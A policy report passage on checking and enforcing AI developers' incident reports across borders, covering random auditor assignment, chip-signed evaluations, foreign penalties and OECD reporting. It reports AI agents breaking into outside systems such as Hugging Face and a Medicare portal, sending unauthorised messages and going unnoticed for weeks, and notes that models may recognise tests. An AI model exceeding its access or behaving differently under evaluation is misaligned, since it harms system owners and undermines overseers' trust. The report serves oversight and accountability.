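In each arrangement in the table, the developer chooses the examiner. An authority could instead keep a list of qualified examiners, draw one at random for each report and pay it from a fund that developers must contribute to. It could then have a second examiner repeat a random fifth of the examinations. An examiner that signed one false report would escape this check 80% of the time, but one that signed five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of having at least one of them re-examined.

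The list of evaluators would be short. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while OpenAI and Anthropic draw on a handful of evaluators and both use METR. The fund would also have to be large, since METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. The developer would have to preserve sealed copies of its logs for the second examiner, who could not repeat a past AI incident the way the engineering colleges could remeasure a chimney. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

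### Letting a chip sign the result

Secure hardware can replace the examiner's word for some narrow claims. Suppose a developer tells a foreign authority that its model answered only 60 of 500 questions on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The authority wants proof but will not show the developer the questions, and the developer will not hand over the model's weights.

The developer and the authority first agree on a program that runs the test and marks the answers. The authority encrypts its questions, the developer encrypts its model's weights, and each gives the other a fingerprint of its data. The developer then loads the program into a protected area of a special chip, which the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip calculates the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The authority checks the signature with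 the manufacturer's public key. If the fingerprint matches the agreed program, the authority releases the key to the questions, and the developer releases the key to the weights.

The program runs the test inside the protected area and produces a statement with the score, the settings, the fingerprints of the model and the test, and a random number that the authority chose for this run. The chip signs the statement. The random number stops the developer from submitting an old result. Because each run needs the authority's key, the authority can count the runs, so the developer cannot run the test 20 times and report the lowest score.

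The signed statement proves that a model with this fingerprint scored 60 out of 500 on this test, provided the chip is secure. Researchers with physical access to such chips have broken their protections, and the developer has the same access here. The authority could reduce this risk by running the test in a neutral data centre. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove mathematically that the fingerprinted model gave the stated answers, without relying on the chip or revealing the weights. But producing one takes far more computing than running the model, which for now makes it impractical for the largest models.

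Neither method shows that the test was the right one. The 500 questions might cover textbook facts when the real danger is a model that helps someone fix a failed experiment. As in any test, the model might recognise that it is being tested. Customers might also use a different version from the one tested, unless the company's public servers produce matching signed fingerprints. The proof can cover an earlier incident only if secure hardware was recording at the time.

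### Accepting another country's auditor

Most countries will never have enough examiners of their own, so they may want to accept a report that an auditor has already signed for another government. The FDA did something similar when it used foreign regulators' inspection reports during the pandemic. Before a country accepts such a report on an AI developer, it should make sure that several conditions hold:

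- The auditor tested a claim that matters under the receiving country's rules. A count of "critical safety incidents" under New York's definition would leave out events that the EU Code requires developers to report.
- The auditor has no shares in the developer and no other important business with it, and somebody other than the developer assigned it. If the developer did choose it, the receiving country should require a repeat check by a second examiner.
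- The auditor lists everything it asked for and did not get.
- The auditor sends the same findings to both governments when it sends them to the developer, and marks anything it removed for security reasons.
- The receiving country can inspect the auditor's working papers and repeat part of the work.
- A public body can discipline the auditor, and tells other countries when it does. The United States created an oversight body for the auditors of listed companies in 2002, with powers to decide who may audit, investigate them and set fines.
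- The auditor accepts liability to the receiving authority, preferably in a country where it has assets.

Common technical standards would make the first condition easier to meet. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that two countries can put the same system in different risk categories, which leads to duplicate assessments. They propose a standard machine-readable file describing a system's risks, which each country could check against its own law. They also note that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, covers how a company manages information, not how a model behaves. An official should therefore not accept an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence about the model.

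Countries can start with partial recognition. An authority might accept a foreign auditor's count of incidents, which a second team can repeat from sealed logs, but judge for itself whether the model is safe enough for the country's hospitals. The Australian committee's proposal to use the international network of safety institutes for independent evaluation would need similar limits. An institute that tests a model before release can attest to the test results, but it would have to examine the developer's logs to say whether an incident report was complete.

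## Penalising false statements across borders

An authority that catches a developer in a false statement, through its own checks or an auditor's, still has to penalise the company, which is difficult when the company's money and managers are in another country. Whether it can do so also depends on what the company did wrong, because some laws against lying do not cover withholding information.

### Four wrongs

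Suppose a developer's agents have broken into five outside systems. The developer makes a false statement if it tells an authority that there was only one break-in. It gives an incomplete answer if the authority asks about all break-ins and the developer describes only two. It fails to report if it never writes, and it reports late if it describes all five after the deadline.

| Law | False statement | Incomplete answer | No report | Late report | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
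|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the delay was undue | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, about catastrophic risk or the company's own safety framework | Only if a required document falls short or misleads | Yes | Yes | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Only if a required report falls short | Yes | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
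| US federal false-statement law (section 1001) | Yes, if knowing and wilful | Only if the company hid a fact it had a duty to disclose | No | No | Five years in prison; for a company, usually $500,000 or twice the gain or loss | Justice Department |

In Europe, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if the company acted intentionally or negligently. It mentions incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in the same clause as requests for information, so it most clearly covers answers to those requests. To fine a company for a false statement in an unrequested notice, the Commission would probably have to argue that the notice breached the duty to report serious incidents.

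The maximum fines differ widely. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set the limit at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only large developers can face California's penalty, according to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers.

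### A lie told only to a foreign authority

Section 1001 covers false statements in matters within the jurisdiction of the US federal government. A developer that lied only to Services Australia would normally fall outside it.

A false letter to a foreign ministry could break California's SB 53, because the ban in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* covers any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", whoever receives it. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as narrowly as New York's act does, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so the ban would not cover a lie about files on a statistics portal. It might cover a false claim about how the company monitors its most dangerous models, but only California's attorney general could sue, and he might have little reason to do so if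 nobody in California was at risk.

American fraud law can protect foreign governments when money or property is at stake. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of men who had used American telephone lines in a scheme to deprive Canada of tax revenue by smuggling liquor into the country. A developer could face a similar charge if it lied to win a contract with a foreign health ministry, but probably not if it lied to avoid stricter rules, because American courts do not usually treat a regulator's control over a company as property.

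Securities law could apply to a lie told to a regulator if the same statement also misled investors. American law bans materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. Suppose a developer falsely tells the Australian government that it has found no other break-ins, then repeats the claim in a document for a share sale. Investors who relied on the claim could sue for their losses. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act, without having to prove that any particular investor relied on it. If the claim appeared only in a confidential letter to the government, investors could hardly say they had relied on it.

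A foreign official can use these rules by asking the developer to publish its most important statements, or to send the same signed statement to a US federal agency investigating the incident. A lie would then be more likely to break American law as well. If the developer will make a claim only in a confidential letter abroad, the official should ask why.

The receiving country may also have its own general law against false statements. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to 12 months in prison, to give a government body information knowing that it is false or misleading by omission. The law already applied when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But it does not punish a company for failing to write, so in 2026 a developer that knowingly sent Australia a misleading notice took a greater legal risk than one that sent nothing.

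### From decision to payment

An authority must first show that its law covers the company. In a copyright case in Ontario, OpenAI argued that it was not located in the province and did no business there, but the court decided it could hear the case, according to Global News' *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*. Ontario's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026 and noted that the company had offered no evidence that a Canadian judgment would conflict with American law, according to HeadTopics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*.

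The authority then has to deliver its papers. The AI Act makes this easier by requiring most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they sell a model there. The representative keeps documents and deals with the AI Office. The authority can deliver a decision to the representative but is unlikely to collect the fine from it, because the fine is on the provider and the representative may be a small firm that performs this service for many clients.

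Before it imposes a fine, the European Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal does not by itself postpone payment, but the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment until the case ends. The guarantee protects the Commission if the company moves its money during several years of litigation.

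If the company does not pay, the Commission can enforce its decision through the courts of any EU member state. Those courts can seize the company's European bank accounts and property, and possibly the money European customers owe it. A developer that sells subscriptions to thousands of European businesses therefore has assets they can seize, even if its servers and offices are in California. If customers pay a separate subsidiary, however, a court may refuse to take the subsidiary's money for the developer's debt.

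Outside the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court's help, which US courts would probably refuse. Under an old common-law rule, courts do not enforce another country's penalties. California's statute on foreign money judgments likewise excludes fines and other penalties. So an Australian regulator could not simply register an unpaid A$50 million fine in San Francisco and have a court seize OpenAI's bank account.

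The leading case on the rule against enforcing foreign penalties, *Huntington v. Attrill* (1893), concerned a false statement. Henry Attrill, a director of a New York company, had signed a sworn certificate that investors had paid in all its capital, which was untrue. This made him personally liable for the company's debts under New York law, and a creditor named Huntington won a judgment against him and tried to collect it in Ontario. Attrill objected that this liability was a penalty. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Canadian cases, ruled for Huntington. It held that a claim is penal if a state brings it to punish a public wrong, whereas Huntington was a private creditor seeking the money he was owed.

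This distinction still matters to a government. Foreign courts will not collect a fine for a false report, because the money goes to the state. They are more likely to help collect compensation for the cost of rebuilding a hacked system, which is more like Huntington's debt. A government that buys AI services can also write the duty to report accurately into its contract, with agreed compensation for breach and disputes sent to arbitration. More than 170 countries, including the United States, have signed a convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The agreed sum must be a plausible estimate of the loss, or the developer can argue that it is a penalty.

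### Fines that companies paid and fines they ignored

The European Commission has fined several companies for giving it wrong information during merger reviews. These cases are the closest precedent for Article 101, since they also involved large foreign companies and the same standard of intent or negligence. The table compares them with privacy fines against Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, and with a fine by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator.

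| Company | Authority and year | Fine | How the authority found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | European Commission, 2017 | €110 million | Facebook's subsidiary WhatsApp announced a change to its privacy policy | Facebook accepted the finding; no sign that it refused to pay |
| General Electric | European Commission, 2019 | €52 million | A third party supplied information | No sign that it refused to pay |
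| Sigma-Aldrich | European Commission, 2021 | €7.5 million | Apparently through a third party, after the merger's approval | No sign that it refused to pay |
| Clearview AI | Italy, Greece and France, 2022 | €20 million each, plus €5.2 million in France for not complying | Complaints and the regulators' own investigations | No known payment |
| Clearview AI | Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | The regulator's own investigation | No known payment |
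| Clearview AI | United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | Joint investigation with Australia's privacy regulator | Still in dispute when a tribunal ruled in October 2025 |
| 4chan | Ofcom, 2025 | £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days | 4chan did not answer Ofcom's requests | 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay |

When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match user accounts between the two services. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that such matching was possible. General Electric said in January 2017 that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, although it was offering customers a 12-megawatt one. Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company, did not disclose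 a research project closely linked to a business that had to be sold for its merger to go ahead.

Facebook's own later announcement exposed one of these false answers, and outsiders seem to have exposed the other two. An AI developer's false answer about an internal incident might leave no trace outside the company. The fines also came late, about three years after Facebook's statements and about six after Sigma-Aldrich's, and the Commission did not reverse its approval of the mergers. Facebook's fine was about 0.6% of the $19 billion price it had announced for WhatsApp, a small price to pay if a false answer saves a deal. The Commission did not find that Facebook's answer had saved this one, since it would have approved the purchase anyway.

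Clearview's EU fines total about €96 million. The company said the Dutch fine was unenforceable because it had no place of business or customers in the EU. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the company had ignored the regulators. A British tribunal threw out a separate UK fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back, so three years after the fine the two sides were still arguing about whether British law applied.

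The 4chan case is smaller but closer to the problem of a company leaving a regulator's question unanswered. Even with every daily penalty included, the company would owe only £26,000, probably less than its legal costs. It had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that Britain could not apply its rules to an American site. The dispute is more about the regulator's authority than the money, so a larger fine would not settle it.

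OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Facebook than Clearview because they have European customers and want to keep them, so the Commission can expect them to pay fines or appeal. But a developer that used its most powerful model only internally and sold nothing abroad could treat foreign fines much as Clearview has.

### British Columbia goes to California

Governments can avoid part of the enforcement problem by suing where the developer has its assets. On 21 September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in San Francisco over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province claims that OpenAI failed to warn police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

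Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the suit has eight counts, including negligence, and that the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school. According to the complaint, employees who reviewed a user's conversations thought the user posed a credible risk and recommended contacting the authorities, but OpenAI's leadership decided the case did not meet the company's threshold. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed but did not require it to share the data with police.

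The province does not need a law that punishes late or false reports, but it must convince the court that OpenAI had a duty to warn someone. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that on 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits over the shooting, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police and that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech. Before the province filed its claim, Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that its legal theory was new and the obstacles were real. If OpenAI wins on the question of duty, other governments will have a strong reason to pass laws creating a duty to notify, because negligence law will not supply one.

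The two sides also disagree about where to hold the trial. OpenAI wants it in British Columbia, and the judge will hear that request on 17 December. The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). In Ontario, by contrast, Canadian publishers sued at home and OpenAI asked for an American court. In both cases OpenAI preferred the court its opponents did not choose, and a foreign authority should expect the same.

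British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had trouble getting documents from OpenAI through an ordinary request. In February, the commissioner's office asked the company about its policies and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's use of ChatGPT. The office says that OpenAI did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. More than eight months after the first request, OpenAI is challenging the order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

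American authorities have similar complaints. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging it had "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has yet tested the allegations.

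Press accounts say the Californian suit is based on public nuisance and the state's general law against unfair business practices, not on SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents he alleges, the total would be only $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. He also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those demands could cost the company far more. Foreign officials should follow the case because internal records that emerge in court may contradict what OpenAI told them.

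### Sanctions that need no foreign court

A government controls its own market, so it can restrict a developer's products without help from abroad. The FDA's import alerts work this way. In serious cases, the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. *After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (Sen, 2026) reports that when more than half of AI services had not publicly committed to new age-check rules, Australia's internet regulator mentioned possible action against "gatekeeper services such as search engines", which connect users to those services. A search engine or app store with a local office is much easier to fine than a foreign developer without one.

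A threat to ban a popular model over a single misleading letter would not be credible, just as it would not be for a drug that a country needs. Officials can choose a narrower penalty, such as delaying approval for government use until the developer corrects its report.

Losing public contracts is a more proportionate sanction. EU procurement rules let public bodies exclude a company for up to three years for grave professional misconduct, or for serious misrepresentation in the information it supplied to qualify for a contract. A false incident report would fit the second ground only if it formed part of the bid. Buyers can make incident reporting part of the bid by asking every bidder to list its reportable incidents and to confirm that its earlier reports to public authorities were accurate.

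### The officer who signs

According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks that fines cannot work because AI companies are too rich, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. His argument about wealth is weaker against a fine that rises with turnover. But personal liability also gives an executive who might go to prison a reason to question a doubtful statement, even if the company would gain from it.

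Britain's Online Safety Act provides a usable model. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer to a request for information. If the company knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer, that manager can face up to two years in prison for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

However, prosecutors must be able to have the manager arrested or extradited. Oliver Schmidt, a German manager at Volkswagen, helped hide from American regulators that the company had cheated on emissions tests. FBI agents arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017, at the end of a holiday, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

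The United States extradites its own citizens, but its treaties usually require that the offence carry more than a year in prison in both countries. Australia's offence of giving false information carries a maximum of 12 months, which falls just short. A country that wants to be able to extradite executives from San Francisco should therefore check its treaty before setting the maximum sentence.

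A signature adds little credibility to a statement if the signatory could not have known whether it was true. A developer might have the statement signed by its head of public policy in Sydney, who has no access to the security team's records. The authority should ask for the signature of an executive who controls those records, and for a short list of the people and files that the executive consulted. The list also makes it harder to claim later that nobody had told the signatory the truth.

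### Australia's proposed offence

An Australian government review has suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit without anyone lying. It would apply when a company's AI model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which could include concealing an incident if the planned law makes reporting compulsory. Both are only options for officials to explore.

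Prosecutors would not have to prove that any employee intended the break-in, and in most of the known cases they could not. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the Medicare incident would have broken the new law. The question is hard because the offence depends on what counts as harm, and his government has called the incident's effects minor.

The offence could also discourage reporting. A developer that discovers a break-in would be asked to give the government evidence that it may have committed a crime. If Australia adopts the offence before its planned protection for companies that report on time, developers will have a strong reason not to report until that protection is in place.

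### Proving intent

In the invented example at the start, the misleading letter of 30 June contained no false sentence. An American prosecutor using section 1001 would have to prove that the company knowingly and wilfully lied or hid something it had a duty to disclose, and the literal truth of each sentence would be a good defence. If the company had sent the same letter in reply to a formal request from the AI Office, the Commission would need to show only that the letter was misleading and that the company had been negligent. SB 53 falls between the two, covering misleading statements but exempting those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

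An investigator could determine whether OpenAI's conflicting statements to Australia about credentials were a mistake, careless or dishonest by checking when one internal record was written and who had read it. If OpenAI's staff learned only after the email of 10 September that the model had retrieved credentials, the email contained an honest mistake. If someone had already recorded this in August, the email was dishonest if the people who wrote it knew, and careless if they didn't.

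Those people may not have written the whole email. According to Bot Mutiny, Guardian Australia reported in October that OpenAI had used AI to help draft it. If a model produces a false sentence and nobody checks it, a prosecutor will struggle to find a person who knowingly lied. A negligence standard avoids this problem because sending a government an unchecked statement is careless, whether a person or a model drafted it.

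American courts will not collect a foreign authority's fine, but a federal statute allows them to order a company to produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a European Commission competition investigation could qualify. Judges may still refuse a request, and the company can contest an order.

### Whether harsh penalties make reports worse

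If every mistake can lead to a fine, developers will let lawyers write their reports. Negligence standards make this worse, because a company with three days to report will get some things wrong. General Electric's case could make developers more cautious still. The company withdrew its merger filing within weeks and filed again with the correct information, but still had to pay €52 million. However, the Commission had already learned the truth from someone else, so the company was fined for an error it corrected only after discovery.

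Low penalties do not produce candour either. Australia had no reporting law for AI incidents, yet OpenAI's email was late, guarded and partly wrong. The answers that Bonta complains about came from a company that faced a lawsuit, so fear may partly explain why those answers were thin, but it does not explain the faults in the Australian email.

How the penalty for a false report compares with the penalty for not reporting matters more than how high penalties are overall. If a false report can cost €600 million and not reporting costs nothing, a developer that is unsure of its facts is safer saying nothing. The maximum penalty for failing to report should therefore be at least as high as the maximum for a false report, as it is under the AI Act and SB 53. A developer should face no penalty for an honest error that it marked as unconfirmed and promptly corrected. Leaving a known error uncorrected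 should be a separate violation, with a penalty that grows each day, because by then the company has the facts and doesn't need to wait for an investigation.

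## Reports to international bodies without powers to inspect

The OECD, through which mostly wealthy countries coordinate economic policy, collects reports from AI developers in many countries, but it cannot fine them, search their offices or make them answer questions. In 2023 the G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The following year they asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies voluntarily applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a reporting framework in 2024 and launched it in February 2025.

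### The questionnaire

The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment and security to the labelling of AI-generated content. One question has a yes-or-no box, and companies answer the rest in their own words. The questions about incidents cover whether a company keeps internal records of how it dealt with them, how it shares information about them and whether it reports them publicly. They do not cover how many incidents there were or when they happened, so a company can answer all 39 questions without disclosing any incidents.

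The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and an analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, that September. The OECD's website says the analysis covered 25 reports, but the abstract says 20 organisations. The higher figure may include reports that arrived later.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0, which is simpler and more structured. It distinguishes companies that develop models from those that build applications and those that use other companies' AI, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also takes account of AI agents. The launch announcement mentions no requirement to give dates or numbers of incidents. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026.

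### What the OECD checks

Before publishing a report, the OECD checks that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Companies that complete a report appear by name and logo on a public list, but the OECD states that listing is neither an endorsement of a company's practices nor a certificate that it follows the code.

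The company must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge and must submit a new report at least every 12 months. The OECD can remove a company from the list if it misses that deadline, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives inaccurate answers or acts in a way that doesn't match its report. But the OECD has no inspectors, so it would usually have to learn of such a mismatch from somebody else.

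### How specific the answers were

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the analysis in ten findings. For example, larger technology firms described more advanced ways of evaluating risks, and companies that serve consumers published more than those that sell to businesses. The summary does not include how many answers contained figures or how many questions companies marked as not applicable. According to the summary, the reports were sometimes hard to compare, partly because the framework defines advanced AI broadly. The first 19 organisations included OpenAI, Google and Fayston Preparatory School.

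*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), an independent commentary for the news service MLex, also noted wide variation between the reports and attributed some of it to the form's lack of structure. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* found that companies were inconsistent in what they disclosed about training data, but that incident management was "increasingly transparent". The incident finding is hard to test because it relies on companies' own descriptions and the form had no question about the number of incidents.

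OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains both precise and vague answers. It says that more than 100 outside testers, speaking a total of 45 languages, tried to make the GPT-4o model misbehave before launch, but its answers about incidents contain no dates or totals. Asked whether it was transparent in any other ways, OpenAI replied that it had already answered "comprehensively" in the same section, a reply that can pass a check that every question has an answer.

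### OpenAI's answers and its conduct in 2026

OpenAI filed its report on 15 April 2025, more than a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The table compares the report's statements about monitoring for incidents and handling them with what later became known.

| What OpenAI told the OECD | What became known in 2026 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| It logs and tracks "significant reported incidents" | Its security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August | No |
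| When appropriate, it makes regulatory disclosures "where required" | It notified the European Commission about Hugging Face, but the AI Office had no formal report on RubyGems when that case became public | Only if the law required a report on RubyGems, which is unclear |
| When appropriate, it posts publicly about incidents "with broader impact" | Outsiders revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases | Not clearly, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate |
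| It tracks identified risks "through to resolution" | A team saw agents' unauthorised messages in late May, but nobody escalated them | Yes, if the messages counted as an identified risk |
| It monitors advanced agents in real time | It did not notice the Medicare break-in for up to 55 days | Yes, if the claim covered experimental models |

OpenAI's late email to Services Australia does not contradict its 2025 answer about disclosure, because Australia had no reporting law and the answer promised nothing to victims. In September 2026, after the wiki case, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. This statement is also consistent with the 2025 answer, which described deciding case by case and did not claim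 that the company had a standard.

The conflicts are clearest where OpenAI wrote without qualifiers. It could reply that the team had not recognised the messages as a risk, or that its claim about monitoring concerned agents in its products. OpenAI vouched for its answers only as of April 2025, and its practices may have changed since. The later events therefore do not prove that it misled the OECD, but they are a good reason to ask for an updated answer. They also show that the rule on removing companies from the list gives companies a reason to write vague reports, because a company that promises little is hard to accuse of breaking its word.

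### Whether unverified reports are worth having

Anyone can make the comparison above because the OECD publishes companies' reports in full, whereas the notices developers send to the AI Office are confidential. Officials can also compare several developers' answers because the companies respond to the same questions. SB 53 bans false answers about catastrophic risk, and publication makes it easier for California's attorney general to spot them. Some companies told the OECD that writing the report had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff, which could help them respond faster to an incident.

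Peer pressure seems to have had limited effect. The table uses the first list of reports, from the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to use Version 2.0.

| Developer | Among the first 19 reports | Pledged to use Version 2.0 by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google | Yes | No |
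| Amazon, Mistral | No | Yes |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |

Amazon committed to the framework in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, but was not among the first 19. Anthropic and Google could still have filed new reports after May 2026 without making a pledge. Meta and xAI do not seem to have suffered for staying out.

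Companies that took part strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that disclosed 12 incidents might rank below one that disclosed none. The OECD could avoid this problem by scoring reports on how many answers contain facts an outsider could check, rather than how safe the company appears.

The strongest objection to these reports is that the OECD's name makes unverified claims look official. The OECD (2025) opened the press release on its analysis by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". A minister who read this would reasonably assume that the OECD had examined the systems, but it had only read what the companies wrote. Hersey more accurately described the reports as showing how well developers think they are doing. Officials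 who quote the reports should attribute the claims to the developer, as in "OpenAI told the OECD", rather than present them as OECD findings.

Companies that employ good writers also benefit from this kind of reporting. The reports are weak evidence until victims, journalists or courts supply facts to check them against.

### What a body without inspectors can do

The OECD's most useful power is choosing the questions. It could ask each model developer how many times in the past 12 months one of its models had entered an outside system without permission, and what the main dates were in each case. Version 2.0 already distinguishes between kinds of organisation, so the OECD could put these questions to frontier developers without burdening small firms or schools.

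It could also publish a grid showing whether each organisation answered each question with a fact, a general description, a reference to another answer or nothing. For 20 organisations and 39 questions, the grid would have 780 cells, which would take one employee about 26 hours to fill in at two minutes each. The employee would not need to judge whether any answer was true, and a journalist could quickly see which organisations had avoided the question about incidents.

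The OECD runs a public incident monitor, so its staff could compare each developer's answers with the monitor's entries and ask about any missing incidents. They can't see confidential notices to the AI Office or California, but they could ask each developer how many such notices it had filed and when. An authority that holds the notices could then check each developer's answer against its files and, if its confidentiality rules allow, tell the OECD only whether they match.

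The OECD's existing rules let it request private supporting documents and extra submissions between annual reports. After a company files, the OECD could use these powers to pick one answer at random and ask the company to have an outside examiner confirm it. If one of a company's ten numerical answers were false, a single check would have only a 10% chance of finding it, but the company would not know in advance which answer would be checked.

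When an answer looks doubtful, the OECD can tell a government that has legal powers. For example, the AI Office could ask OpenAI in a formal request whether it still monitors all its agents in real time. A misleading reply could then lead to a fine, whereas the OECD might remove OpenAI from a list.

Because the framework is voluntary, harder questions might drive companies away when the OECD wants more of them to join. That risk is worth taking with frontier developers, because a long list of participants is of little use to a foreign official if they omit their incidents. A developer that left after the OECD asked for a count of its incidents would also draw attention to the number it did not want to give.

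### Warnings passed between governments

Foreign governments may also learn of incidents from the developer's home government. On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An earlier attempt stalled in 2024, when the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea in spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

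A warning can get lost at several points before it reaches another country. Suppose that a developer discovers 80% of serious incidents and tells its government about 75% of those, and that the government passes on half of the incidents reported to it. The other country then hears about only 30% of incidents (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5). If it thought there was a 40% chance of a serious incident in a given month, a month without a warning should lower its estimate only to about 32%. It also could not tell whether the developer or the government was responsible for the silence. Delays add up too. OpenAI's email took nine days to get from one Australian agency to the Prime Minister's office, even within one country.

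The United States may have little to pass on, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report break-ins by their agents. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into the Medicare portal would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

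EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) relays Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government therefore has a strong reason to explain an intrusion the other side is likely to notice. It has much less reason to mention one that nobody would find, because the warning could reveal what its companies' models can do. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent, so the country that receives such an explanation should ask for technical evidence, such as the network addresses the agent used, and compare it with its own logs.

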